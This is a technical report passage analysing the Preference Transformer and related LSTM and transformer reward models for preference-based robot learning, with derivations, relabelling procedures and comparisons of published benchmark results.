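The Preference Transformer computes its rewards from only the segment so far, because an agent learning as it acts couldn't use a reward that depended on the future. Its weights can depend on the whole segment during reward-model training, because the person has already watched all of it before answering. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in reward models for robots. A model that receives only the recording so far can score a robot while it works, whereas one that receives the full recording has more evidence but can't score the robot until the end.

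### What a label changes

In a model that adds up rewards, a label produces the same gradient for the reward of every step in a segment. In the Preference Transformer, the derivative of the score with respect to $\hat r_t$ is $w_t$, so the gradient for each reward is scaled by its weight. In the example, the gradient for the reward of step 3 is three times as large as the gradient for the reward of step 1.

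A label also changes the weights. If $e_{it}=\langle q_i,k_t\rangle$ is the attention score before the softmax, differentiating the segment score gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{it}}=\frac1H A_{it}(\hat r_t-z_i).$$

Raising the attention on a step therefore raises the segment score if that step's reward is above the row's current average, and lowers the score if the reward is below it. For the first row of the example, where the average is 1.4, the three derivatives are about −0.03, −0.09 and 0.12. Training therefore moves attention towards step 3, which has the highest reward, when a person prefers this segment, and towards the other two steps when a person rejects it.

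Changes to the weights and changes to the rewards can partly substitute for each other. Weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) with rewards of (1, 0, 2) give a score of 1.4, and so do equal weights with rewards of (0.6, 0, 3.6). A single label isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Labels on many segments narrow the choice, because the architecture gives the same early steps the same rewards whatever follows them. They still don't guarantee a unique answer, since history-dependent rewards with equal weights can already represent any scoring rule.

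The weights do limit one kind of change that a recurrent model allows. As the previous section explained, an LSTM can add an amount to each reward that depends only on the step number, and these amounts cancel when two segments have the same length. In the Preference Transformer, adding them changes each segment's score by their weighted average. If the weights differ between the two segments, these averages generally differ too and don't cancel.

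### An average instead of a sum

Every row of the attention matrix sums to one, so the importance weights do as well:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}A_{it}=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}1=1.$$

The segment score is therefore a weighted average of the rewards and always lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

Kim and colleagues present their scoring formula as a generalisation of the standard model, saying that the two match if the reward depends only on the current step and every weight is 1. This is true of the general formula, where the weights can be any numbers, but their attention layer can't give every step a weight of 1 unless the segment has only one step. The closest it can come is uniform attention, where every weight is $1/H$ and the score is the standard sum divided by $H$.

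If all segments have the same length, this factor does not limit what the model can express, because the model can make its rewards $H$ times larger. For example, segments A and B from the key task each have 12 steps, and their true rewards add up to 3 for A and 0 for B. With uniform weights and a reward of 1 for each treasure step with the key, the scores are 0.25 and 0, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is only 0.56. To reach the 0.95 that the plain sum gives, that reward has to rise to 12.

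Alternatively, the model could put all of A's weight on its three treasure steps, and a reward of 3 per step would then be enough. But a segment with only one treasure step would get the same score if all its weight went to that step, so the score would no longer reflect how long the agent stayed. The network could still account for duration by giving later treasure steps higher rewards or by spreading the weight more evenly. Concentrating the weight heavily on a few steps is better suited to a viewer who cares whether something happened than to one who cares how often it happened.

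The difference between a sum and an average matters more when segments have different lengths. Suppose one segment has 50 steps and another has 100, and every step in both has a reward of 0.1. The sums are 5 and 10, so a model that adds up rewards predicts a 99.3% chance that a person prefers the longer segment. If every reward is −0.1, it predicts the same chance for the shorter one. A model that averages rewards predicts a tie in both cases. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its prediction, because both averages shift by that constant. With sums, the longer segment's total shifts more, because the constant is added once per step.

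Neither a sum nor an average is right for every task. If the goal is to keep a robot balanced, more good steps are better, and a sum reflects this. In a race to a goal, extra steps are worse, which a sum can reflect through negative rewards. An average fits a viewer who judges the quality of the movement and ignores how long it lasts, as Fredrickson and Kahneman's film viewers mostly did.

*SP3O* (2026) notes that most preference-based work assumes a person's choice depends on the undiscounted sum of the rewards in a segment. The Preference Transformer instead weights the steps and averages rather than sums. Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments in all their experiments, so averaging could not create a preference for longer or shorter segments during training.

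### Size and training

The standard model is small, with one causal layer with four heads followed by a preference attention layer with one head. The vectors in both layers have 256 entries. A 100-step segment enters the causal layer as 200 vectors. In the preference attention layer, the query and key matrices have 131,072 weights in total, while the linear map that produces the reward has 256, excluding any bias terms.

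Kim and colleagues trained the Preference Transformer for 10,000 gradient steps with a batch size of 256. With 1,000 labelled queries, that is about 2,560 passes through the data if every batch is full. To limit overfitting, they used dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the units during training, and a small penalty on large weights. Training on 1,000 labelled queries for AntMaze, a task in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

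The Preference Transformer paper reports that more attention layers and longer training can improve performance, but it kept the model small for speed. The double backflip experiment used a larger version with three causal layers and eight heads. It also trained the agent online, collecting 100 new comparisons at each of three stages and training the reward model for 100 epochs each time. The backflip result therefore applies to the larger model, and the standard configuration might not have achieved it.

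Later work has reused the implementation. The code for *PrefMMT*, according to its listing on Ecosyste.ms, builds on it and keeps the 100-step segments.

### Why language reward models need only one score

Reward models for language also use causal transformers and the Bradley-Terry model, but they usually have no step rewards or importance weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which the model reads a prompt and a response as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A linear layer then turns the hidden vector at the last token into a single score for the whole response.

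The last position is the natural place to read the score because, in a causal transformer, only that position can depend on every token. In this report's notation, the segment score is $\hat r_H$, as if the last step had a weight of 1 and all the others had 0. Earlier tokens still affect the score through the attention layers, but their contributions are no longer separate terms in a sum.

A single score is enough if the learning algorithm uses a reward only at the end of a response, but it is less useful for relabelling a dataset of robot behaviour, where every step needs a reward. Applying the same linear layer at earlier tokens would produce scores, but preference training would not have trained the model to score unfinished responses. Early and colleagues' embedding-space LSTM had the same weakness.

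Some language reward models produce more than one output. Outcome reward models predict at each token whether the final answer will be correct. One version averages these outputs over all tokens before converting the result into a probability, which is equivalent to scoring with equal importance weights. Process reward models give a score at the end of each reasoning step and learn from labels on those steps, so they rely less on inferring from one overall judgement which steps were good. The Preference Transformer has to make that inference because people label only the pair of segments.

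Language reward models also start from a pretrained language model, whereas the Preference Transformer learns its representation of robot movements from the labelled segments alone. The textbook recommends training language reward models for a single pass through the preference data, because more would lead to overfitting.

### Newer transformer reward models for robots

Many recent reward models for robots start from a pretrained vision-language model, a transformer that processes both images and text. This lets one reward model cover many tasks, with a written instruction specifying the goal. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, catalogue 114 methods that use pretrained models in some way. The outputs range from a probability of success to a comparison between two attempts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most common output is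 a single number for a state or clip. The word "transformer" in a model's name is therefore weak evidence that the model has a counterpart to $w_t$.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the clearest example of explicit step weights. It also scores a segment as $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$, but it derives the weights from expert demonstrations, giving larger weights to steps that resemble what an expert did. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so the method weights steps unequally without making rewards depend on history, whereas the Preference Transformer does both. Because the weights come from outside the preference labels, training can't adjust them freely to fit those labels. However, the method requires demonstrations, and the weights will be less useful where people care about something the demonstrations don't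 show.

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict an episode's return, then uses its attention to assign a reward to each step. To find the reward for one step, it keeps only that step's entry in the last row of the attention matrix and runs the rest of the calculation. The result depends on both the attention to the step and the step's value, whereas in the Preference Transformer the value alone is the reward, and the weight combines attention from every row. Attention-based reward shaping also learns from returns instead of preferences, so its results wouldn't establish how well attention weights can be learned from human comparisons.

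*PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preference labels from one task to another and weights each labelled pair of trajectories in the preference loss, so that doubtful labels count for less. The model scores each trajectory as a whole, and because the weights apply to pairs rather than steps, they don't show which moments mattered.

Other models change the reward output. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) transfers labels between tasks, which introduces errors. Its reward model splits the vector for each step into two halves and computes a mean reward from one and a variance from the other. The variance measures how uncertain the reward is, not how important the step is, so a trivial step can have a higher variance than a decisive one.

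*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a model for robot manipulation, keeps the causal step rewards but drops the weighted sum. It builds on a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. In training, it receives two videos of eight frames each, one after the other. A learned marker follows every frame of the first video, and the model estimates task progress at each marker. It predicts the preference at another marker after both videos. Because attention is causal, each progress estimate depends only on the frames up to that point, while the preference depends on both videos in full.

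In this design, a separate output layer computes the preference directly from the final marker's vector instead of comparing two segment scores. A preference label can therefore affect the progress estimates only through the parameters that the two outputs share, whereas in the Preference Transformer it affects every step's reward through the score. Robometer learns its progress estimates mainly from expert demonstrations, in which the target rises evenly from the first frame to 1 at the last. The researchers also generate the preference labels automatically, for example by pairing a success with a failure or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards. They report that the preference objective helped the model distinguish successful from poor attempts even when the training data contained only expert demonstrations, so the shared parameters seem to pass on useful information.

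The researchers fixed the segment length at eight frames to prevent the model from using the length of a video as a sign of its quality. Averaging the rewards instead of summing them would not have ruled this out, because attention can still detect how many frames there are.

Three other reward models use transformers in different ways. *RoboReward* (2026) introduces models with four and eight billion parameters that give a grade from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode, much like a language reward model. *CLIFT* (2026) uses human preferences to choose among candidate reward sequences, then trains a vision-language model to output the chosen reward for every step. Because the model learns these step rewards directly, its training doesn't require importance weights. *HALO* (2025) uses human preferences to train a reward model for robot navigation. Its transformer processes only the current camera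 image, and the model weights regions of the image by their relevance to the robot's intended path. The reward therefore can't use information from earlier steps.

Step-by-step outputs also don't guarantee that a model tracks what has happened. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank whole attempts, but the step-level scores followed how far an attempt had advanced more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. RoboReward filtered completed attempts well but was the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its earlier progress. Training on successful demonstrations can encourage this kind of error, because a score that simply rises with time fits them well.

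## Labelling single steps for policy training

A reward model learns from scores for whole segments, but a policy learns from rewards for single steps. Errors in single steps can cancel out in a segment's score, but the policy receives each of them. These errors can be harmful in offline learning, because the algorithm may combine parts of different recordings into a route that appears in none of them (trajectory stitching). Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) warn in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that overestimated rewards make the algorithm overvalue such routes.

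With a history-dependent model, a step's reward also depends on which earlier steps the network receives, so the same trained network can give a step different rewards under different labelling procedures.

### Running a recurrent model through an episode

A recurrent model starts each episode from its initial hidden state, then updates that state and outputs a reward at every step. This works both for recorded episodes and for an agent that is still acting. Early and colleagues placed their model between the agent and a simulator that gave no rewards, and the model computed the agent's reward after each action.

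Suppose the key task lasts 300 steps instead of 100, and the agent visits the key zone at step 50 but doesn't reach the treasure until step 200. The hand-made LSTM from earlier still has a 1 in its memory cell, so it gives the correct reward of about 1. If the agent had never visited the key zone, the slight leak in the gates would have raised the cell's value to only 0.009, giving a reward of about 0.01.

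In that example, the initial state means "no key", which is true at the start of every episode but may be false at the start of a training segment cut from the middle of one. Suppose the agent already had the key in half of the training segments that show treasure but no key visit, and people's labels reflect this. The LSTM then learns to give such treasure steps a compromise reward between 0 and 1. It would give the same reward, instead of 0, for treasure reached at the start of a real episode, when the agent certainly has no key.

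Episode length causes another mismatch. Training on segments of equal length doesn't stop an LSTM from adding, say, 0.01 times the step number to every reward. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, this would raise the final reward by 10, far more than the 1 a treasure step is worth.

One remedy is to restart the LSTM for every label and run it over only the latest 100 steps. This matches the training length, but it discards information from earlier steps and takes up to 100 updates per label instead of one. Kim and colleagues describe a similar procedure for the Preference Transformer, but they don't describe how they labelled steps with their LSTM baseline.

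### The transformer's sliding window

To label step $t$, Kim and colleagues give the Preference Transformer the last $H$ steps, from $t-H+1$ to $t$, and keep only the reward it outputs for step $t$. The window then moves forward by one step, and the network processes the new window from scratch. With $H=100$, the label for step 200 depends on steps 101 to 200. Near the start of an episode, fewer than 100 steps exist, so the input has to be shorter or padded. *PrefMMT* uses the same procedure.

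The network's input contains nothing from before the window. In the 300-step version of the key task, the agent that reaches the treasure at step 200 collected its key at step 50, outside the window. Another agent could make the same moves from step 101 onwards without having had the key. The two windows are identical, so the network must give both agents the same reward, although the true reward is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. More labels or a larger network would not change this.

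The cutoff can also give the agent a reason to behave oddly. Suppose an agent collects the key at step 50 and then stays in the treasure zone, and the model rewards being there only when the window contains a key visit. The reward continues until step 149, the last step whose window includes step 50, and then drops to zero. Returning to the key zone would restore the reward after seven steps outside the treasure zone. Under the true reward, the agent would gain nothing from that trip.

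From step 100 onwards, the reward also always comes from the last position in the window, although training used the rewards at every position. Any amount the transformer adds to a reward based only on its position is therefore the same for every label after the first 99. This stops that amount from making the rewards drift upwards as the episode goes on, which is an advantage over running an LSTM through the whole episode.

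The disadvantage is that the last position receives only a small part of the training. A set of 1,000 queries contains 2,000 segments and 200,000 step rewards, but only 2,000 of those are at position 100. The same layer produces the reward at every position, so much of what the model learns at other positions should carry over to the last. But if the model gives little importance weight to the ends of segments, training barely adjusts the outputs that will later label the dataset.

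The labels also differ from the rewards the model computed in training. The first step of a segment had no history in training, but in labelling it may come with 99 earlier steps. The new labels for a segment therefore may not add up to the total reward the model assigned it in training.

### What the policy maximises

The sliding window keeps the reward $\hat r_t$ and discards the importance weight $w_t$. The policy then maximises a sum of rewards without these weights, usually with later rewards discounted, whereas the preference model learned to predict choices from a weighted average.

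The table shows how this can change a ranking, assuming that labelling reproduces the step rewards exactly. It uses the two three-step segments from the earlier example and adds a second model that makes the same predictions with equal weights.

| Segment and model | Step rewards | Weights | Segment score | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First segment, unequal weights | 1, 0, 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
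| First segment, equal weights | 0.6, 0, 3.6 | 1/3 each | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Second segment, either model | 1, 1, 1 | any | 1 | 3 |

Both models predict a probability of 0.60 that a person prefers the first segment. After relabelling, the model with equal weights still gives the first segment a higher total, 4.2 to 3, but the other model gives both segments the same total. If the reward of 2 were 1.7 instead, the first segment's weighted score would be 1.22, above the second's 1, but its unweighted sum would be 2.7, below the second's 3. The policy would then favour the segment that the preference model ranks lower. Two models that fit the labels equally well can therefore train different policies.

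Keeping the weights would not be straightforward. Each weight depends on later steps, which a running agent hasn't reached yet. A fixed dataset contains those steps, but each step belongs to up to 100 windows and can have a different weight in each, so there is no single weight to multiply its reward by. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work. They suggest using them to weight the learning algorithm's updates, which could make it more stable, or to choose more informative queries.

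*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also weights the steps, so the same question applies to it. The question doesn't apply to PrefMMT or the LSTM baseline, because they have no separate weights to discard.

Preference labels also don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that adding a constant to every reward changes the Q-function, the estimate of total future reward after an action. The constant matters most when an episode can end early. If falling ends the episode, a robot gets a higher total reward by falling early when every step gives −1, and by staying upright when every step gives +1. Before policy training, Kim and colleagues normalise the learned rewards by subtracting a constant, dividing by the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset and multiplying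 by the maximum episode length.

When an agent learns online, the reward labels also go out of date as the reward model is retrained. In the double backflip experiment, the agent first explored for 10,000 steps using a reward that didn't come from people. Kim and colleagues then collected preference labels and retrained the reward model every 10,000 steps, relabelling all the stored experience each time.

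### Whether the policy can see the history

Even perfect labels may not be enough if the policy receives only the current state. Suppose half of the recorded visits to a spot in the treasure zone happened with the key and half without, and the reward model correctly labels them 1 and 0. A learning algorithm that receives only the position will estimate an average reward of 0.5 there. It will therefore overestimate the value of going straight to the treasure without the key, which earns nothing. Halfway between the zones, the agent should go up if it has the key and down if it doesn't, but it can't determine from its position whether it has the key.

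Hejna and Sadigh make this objection to both LSTM and transformer reward models. They call the combination with an ordinary offline algorithm "theoretically inconsistent", because the algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Their alternative removes the separate reward model and the labelling stage. It trains the Q-function $Q$ directly on preferences and obtains the reward it implies by rearranging the usual equation for $Q$:

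$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Here $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This removes the inconsistency, but the implied reward is Markovian, so it can't represent the key task unless the state includes the key.

Early and colleagues instead gave the policy the LSTM's hidden state as extra input. For an LSTM, it matters which vector the policy receives. In the hand-made solution, the output gate is closed outside the treasure zone, so $h_t$ is about 0 there and only the memory cell $c_t$ records whether the agent has the key. A policy given $h_t$ still wouldn't know whether to go up or down. In the trained models, however, the hidden states for "key" and "no key" were clearly separate. A GRU avoids the problem because it has only one vector.

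Early and colleagues tested this approach by training agents online with standard algorithms, for 400 episodes on the four tasks in the square and 800 on Lunar Lander. They then scored the agents' behaviour with the true reward. For comparison, they trained some agents with the true reward and the true hidden quantity, and others with the true reward alone.

The agents trained on the true reward but given no hidden information did poorly, which shows how much the policy's input matters. Among the learned models, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents. These agents did nearly as well as those given the true hidden quantity, and did better on Timer and Lunar Lander.

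On Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTM models learned to land and collected the full reward of 49 for staying on the pad. Only agents trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to take off again and hover, which earned them around 200 at their best. The others almost never earned anything for hovering. The embedding-space LSTM had predicted returns slightly more accurately on this task, so accurate return predictions did not guarantee rewards and hidden states that a policy could learn from.

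Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states were easier for a policy to use than the true ones, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped. Scale could be part of the explanation. The true hidden quantity is a count that reaches 100 in Timer and 50 in Lunar Lander, the two tasks where the LSTM did better. In the other three tasks it stays between −1 and 1, as the LSTM's output always does. If the agents received the counts unscaled, the large numbers may have made learning harder. The reward models used to train these agents had learned from exact returns, not from human comparisons.

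Kim and colleagues gave the policy only the current state in their main experiments, but they also tested policies that received some history. They trained these policies using reward models learned from human preferences, on four AntMaze datasets and four locomotion datasets (hopping and walking robots). On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, policies trained with the LSTM reward model averaged 19.96 on AntMaze and 51.92 on locomotion, while those trained with the Preference Transformer averaged 37.79 and 76.91. The Preference Transformer policies scored higher on all eight datasets.

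These averages were 4 to 19 points below those of policies that received only the current state, and 12 of the 16 individual scores fell. Kim and colleagues think this is because the offline algorithm and its settings were designed for Markovian problems.

However, the only history they added was the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. In the key task, that reward would be 0 everywhere between the two zones, with or without the key, so it wouldn't help the policy decide where to go. The test is therefore little evidence of the value of a fuller history. It also didn't use the LSTM's state, whose main advantage here is that it already summarises the history compactly. For the transformer, giving the policy everything that the reward depends on would mean adding the other 99 steps of the window. Even in the key task, with two coordinates and one action per step, that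 is 297 extra numbers, compared with four for an LSTM whose $h_t$ and $c_t$ have two numbers each.

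## Head-to-head results on the same preference labels

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on the same human labels: a Markovian network, the LSTM baseline and the Preference Transformer. They then trained policies on each model's rewards with the same offline algorithm. The Preference Transformer's policies had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, but their lead varies a lot between datasets. The experiment doesn't show which part of the model produced the lead.

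### Twelve datasets with human labels

The comparison covers 12 datasets. The four AntMaze datasets use a medium or a large maze, with either "play" recordings, which have hand-picked goals, or "diverse" recordings, which have random starts and goals. In the four locomotion datasets, a one-legged robot (Hopper) or a two-legged one (Walker2d) has to move forward. The "medium-replay" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" recordings mix expert and weaker behaviour. In the four Robosuite datasets, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin, and the recordings come from either one skilled human operator or six operators of varying skill.

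Kim and colleagues answered all the queries themselves, following written rules. In AntMaze, the main aim was to reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling. A robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal ranked lower even if it was closer. In Hopper, an unsteady landing counted against a clip even if the robot travelled further.

Implicit Q-Learning, a standard offline algorithm, then trained the policies with its original settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over eight runs. AntMaze and locomotion scores again run from 0 (random) to 100 (expert), and Robosuite scores are percentage success rates. The "task reward" column gives scores for policies trained on the benchmark's own reward.

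| Dataset | Task reward | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, play | 73.9 | 31.1 ± 17.0 | 62.9 ± 6.0 | 70.1 ± 3.8 |
| AntMaze medium, diverse | 68.1 | 19.4 ± 9.2 | 20.1 ± 17.1 | 65.3 ± 3.6 |
| AntMaze large, play | 48.8 | 24.3 ± 14.0 | 14.1 ± 3.6 | 42.4 ± 10.0 |
| AntMaze large, diverse | 44.4 | 5.9 ± 6.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.6 ± 3.7 |
| AntMaze average | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
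| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 57.9 ± 40.6 | 84.5 ± 4.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 73.6 | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 38.6 ± 35.6 | 69.0 ± 33.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 73.1 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 77.0 ± 3.0 | 71.3 ± 10.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.8 | 108.3 ± 3.9 | 110.4 ± 0.9 | 110.1 ± 0.2 |
| Locomotion average | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Lift cube, one operator | 96.8 | 84.8 ± 6.2 | 91.5 ± 5.4 | 91.8 ± 5.9 |
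| Lift cube, six operators | 86.8 | 91.0 ± 4.0 | 90.8 ± 5.8 | 86.8 ± 6.0 |
| Move can, one operator | 74.5 | 68.0 ± 9.1 | 62.0 ± 10.9 | 69.7 ± 5.9 |
| Move can, six operators | 56.3 | 47.5 ± 3.5 | 30.5 ± 8.7 | 50.5 ± 6.5 |
| Robosuite average | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The Preference Transformer scores higher than the LSTM on nine of the 12 datasets. The evidence is strongest in AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer's lead on three of the four mazes is more than seven times the standard error estimated from the variation between runs. Chance differences between runs are therefore very unlikely to explain those leads.

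The transformer's lead in locomotion comes entirely from Hopper, where it averages 76.8 and the LSTM 48.3. On Walker2d, the LSTM is slightly ahead, with 93.7 against 90.7. Hopper scores also vary widely. On one dataset, the LSTM's scores have a mean of 57.9 and a standard deviation of 40.6, which suggests that some runs produced a good policy and others almost completely failed. The transformer's lead on each Hopper dataset is less than twice its standard error.

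The Robosuite gap comes mostly from one dataset, the can task with recordings from six operators, where the transformer leads by 20 points. On the other three datasets, the transformer averages 82.7 and the LSTM 81.4. The two models nearly tie on lifting the cube with recordings from one operator, and the LSTM leads by four points on the same task with recordings from six.

The LSTM beats the Markovian network on only six of the 12 datasets. If history dependence alone were enough to improve the reward on these tasks, the LSTM should have won on more of them. Kim and colleagues argue that AntMaze requires context such as the robot's direction, but the state already includes the robot's velocity and orientation. A Markovian model can therefore detect from a single step that the robot is moving the wrong way or has flipped over, though wandering is harder to recognise this way.

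The standard deviations also leave out uncertainty from the preference labels. All eight runs on a dataset used the same labels, so the spread comes from the random seeds used in training. Different queries, or a different person answering them, could have changed the results by an amount this experiment can't estimate.

### Human judges

The scores measure the benchmark's task reward, which doesn't exactly match what the labellers were judging. A reward model that learned to penalise clumsy movements might produce an agent that the labeller prefers but that scores lower. For each AntMaze task, Kim and colleagues therefore also watched pairs of trajectories from agents trained with different reward models and chose the better one, without knowing which model had trained which agent. Across 40 trials, they preferred the Preference Transformer's agents to both the Markovian network's and the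 LSTM's.

This supports the AntMaze scores but isn't independent of them, because the judges had also labelled the training data and designed the model. They skipped any pair in which both agents failed equally, so the results show which agent they preferred when they saw a meaningful difference, but not how often the agents differed. The test covered only the group of tasks where the transformer's scores were furthest ahead.

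### The scripted teacher

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted teacher that summed the task reward over each segment and always chose the segment with the higher total. This teacher fits the standard model's assumptions exactly because its rewards are Markovian and every step counts equally.

| Tasks and labels | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
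| AntMaze, scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Locomotion, human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Locomotion, scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Robosuite, human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |
| Robosuite, scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

With scripted labels, the LSTM has the best locomotion average, 85.56 against 80.10 for the Preference Transformer. Its lead over the transformer is due to a single noisy dataset, Hopper medium-expert, where the LSTM scored 86.0 ± 37.9 and the transformer 39.1 ± 29.3. On the other three locomotion datasets, the transformer averages 93.8 and the LSTM 85.5.

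The scripted AntMaze results seem to contain errors. The LSTM and the Preference Transformer have the same entry on the medium play dataset, 66.13 ± 3.36. The scores also average 26.44 for the Markovian network and 50.47 for the transformer, while the paper gives 26.31 and 50.00. The LSTM's average is correct. If the transformer's score on the medium play dataset were 64.25, its average would be exactly 50.00, so somebody may have copied the LSTM's entry into the transformer's column, though that wouldn't explain the Markovian mismatch. These discrepancies are too small to change the order of the three models.

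The more important result is that the transformer still leads in AntMaze when the labels come from a simple sum of Markovian rewards. Its lead over the LSTM falls from 25 points to 11, but it stays almost 24 points ahead of the Markovian network, whose form exactly matches this teacher. Matching the way people judge clips is therefore unlikely to explain the transformer's whole advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that it uses history to produce a better-shaped reward, meaning one that guides the policy more effectively towards the goal. Another possible explanation is that the larger network learns better from these labels.

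It is also unclear which reward the AntMaze teacher added up. The paper describes the task reward as non-zero only near the goal, so most random pairs of clips would tie. But it explains one of the teacher's choices by saying the robot was closer to the goal, which suggests the reward rises with progress.

The transformer's lead over the LSTM is larger with human labels than with scripted labels in all three groups of tasks. The transformer may capture something in human judgement that the LSTM misses, or any mistakes in the human labels may affect the two networks differently. Kim and colleagues found that people and the scripted teacher often disagreed. In one AntMaze query, the scripted label favoured the robot closer to the goal, while the person chose the other because the first had flipped over. They warn that tests with scripted labels can therefore be misleading.

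### Two changes at once

The LSTM baseline adds up its step rewards with equal weight, whereas the Preference Transformer learns an importance weight for each step. The two models also differ in their encoder, the part of the network that processes the past. Separating the effects of encoder and weighting requires testing all four combinations, and the experiment includes only two.

| | Equal weights | Learned importance weights |
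|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM baseline | Not tested |
| Causal transformer | Not tested | Preference Transformer |

Both missing models would be easy to build. An LSTM with weighting could feed its hidden state and the current step's features into the preference attention layer. A transformer without weighting could keep that layer's linear map from vectors to rewards, drop the queries and keys, and score a segment by summing the rewards.

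If an LSTM with weighting scored 45 in AntMaze, weighting would account for most of the gap between the baseline's 24 and the Preference Transformer's 49. If the LSTM with weighting stayed near 24 and a transformer without weighting scored 45, the encoder would account for most of the gap. If both of these missing models scored about 24, the transformer and the weighting would help only in combination.

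Weighting doesn't enlarge the set of possible segment scores, so any benefit would have to come from easier training or from step rewards that suit the policy better.

The weighting also changes the scale of the score, since the importance weights sum to one. Suppose two 100-step segments differ by 0.1 in the reward of every step. Summing the rewards gives a score difference of 10 and a predicted preference of 0.99995, while averaging them gives a difference of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.52. Early in training, a model that sums rewards could therefore make very confident predictions from small random differences between its outputs, and it may need a different learning rate. A fair test of a transformer without weighting should include both a sum and an average.

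The transformer is also larger than the LSTM, even with the LSTM's doubled hidden dimensions. Hejna and Sadigh count 2.94 million parameters for the Preference Transformer method and 0.51 million for the LSTM method. These totals appear to include the policy-learning networks, because their own method, which has no reward network, has 0.28 million. Subtracting that leaves about 2.66 million for the transformer and 0.23 million for the LSTM. The transformer figure looks high for the one-layer model that Kim and colleagues describe, which should have roughly a million parameters if its feed-forward network has the usual width. Even at that size, the transformer would be about four times as large as the LSTM.

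Work on policies offers a cleaner comparison. The Decision Transformer is a policy that predicts the next action from a sequence of states, actions and rewards. In *How Crucial Is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, Siebenborn, Belousov and colleagues (2022) replaced its transformer with an LSTM and left everything else unchanged. They tested both versions on swinging up and balancing a pendulum, in simulation and on physical hardware, and found that the transformer version performed poorly on continuous control. Because the models were choosing actions, the result doesn't predict which network would make a better reward model. But it does show that the success of a system containing a transformer doesn't establish that the transformer was responsible.

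### A rerun with 100 queries per task

The *PrefMMT* paper reran the Markovian network, the Preference Transformer, and an LSTM reward model based on Early and colleagues' work. It used Kim and colleagues' human labels for AntMaze and locomotion, and new human labels for four tasks from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer and closing a window. Each model learned from the same 100 queries per task. Implicit Q-Learning again trained the policies, and the scores are averages over five runs.

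The new model in that paper processes states and actions in two separate streams. In each stream, a three-layer causal transformer first attends to earlier steps. A joint encoder then lets the states attend to earlier and current actions, and the actions to earlier and current states. The model averages the two streams to get one reward per step and adds up those rewards. The paper also tested PrefIntra, which leaves out the joint encoder, and PrefInter, which leaves out the separate transformers.

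| Reward model | AntMaze | Locomotion | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 48.78 | 75.95 | 62.55 |
| Markovian | 17.30 | 69.47 | 63.29 |
| LSTM | 9.42 | 66.88 | 62.44 |
| Preference Transformer | 41.08 | 83.00 | 62.34 |
| PrefIntra | 37.81 | 71.34 | 62.54 |
| PrefInter | 37.88 | 78.44 | 62.18 |
| Full two-stream model | 56.42 | 88.26 | 73.11 |

The Preference Transformer again beats the LSTM on every AntMaze and locomotion dataset. On Meta-World, each model scores higher on two of the four tasks, and their averages differ by 0.1. Policies trained on the task reward score no higher there, so the recorded behaviour or the policy algorithm may be limiting both models' scores.

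PrefIntra and PrefInter are the closest available substitutes for a transformer without importance weighting. Both use causal attention and sum their rewards, with no separate layer for importance weights. In AntMaze, they score about 28 points more than the LSTM, while the Preference Transformer scores about 32 points more, so the encoder could account for most of the Preference Transformer's lead. The locomotion results are less clear, with the Preference Transformer leading the LSTM by 16 points and the two substitutes leading it by 4 and 12.

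The full two-stream model also has no separate importance weights, and its averages are higher than the Preference Transformer's in all three groups. So a transformer reward model doesn't need explicit weights to perform well. *PrefMMT* argues that its sum doesn't really weight rewards equally, because attention inside the network already influences the size of each reward. The same argument applies to any history-dependent model, including an LSTM, whose gates control how strongly earlier steps affect a reward. Each reward still has a weight of 1 in the segment score.

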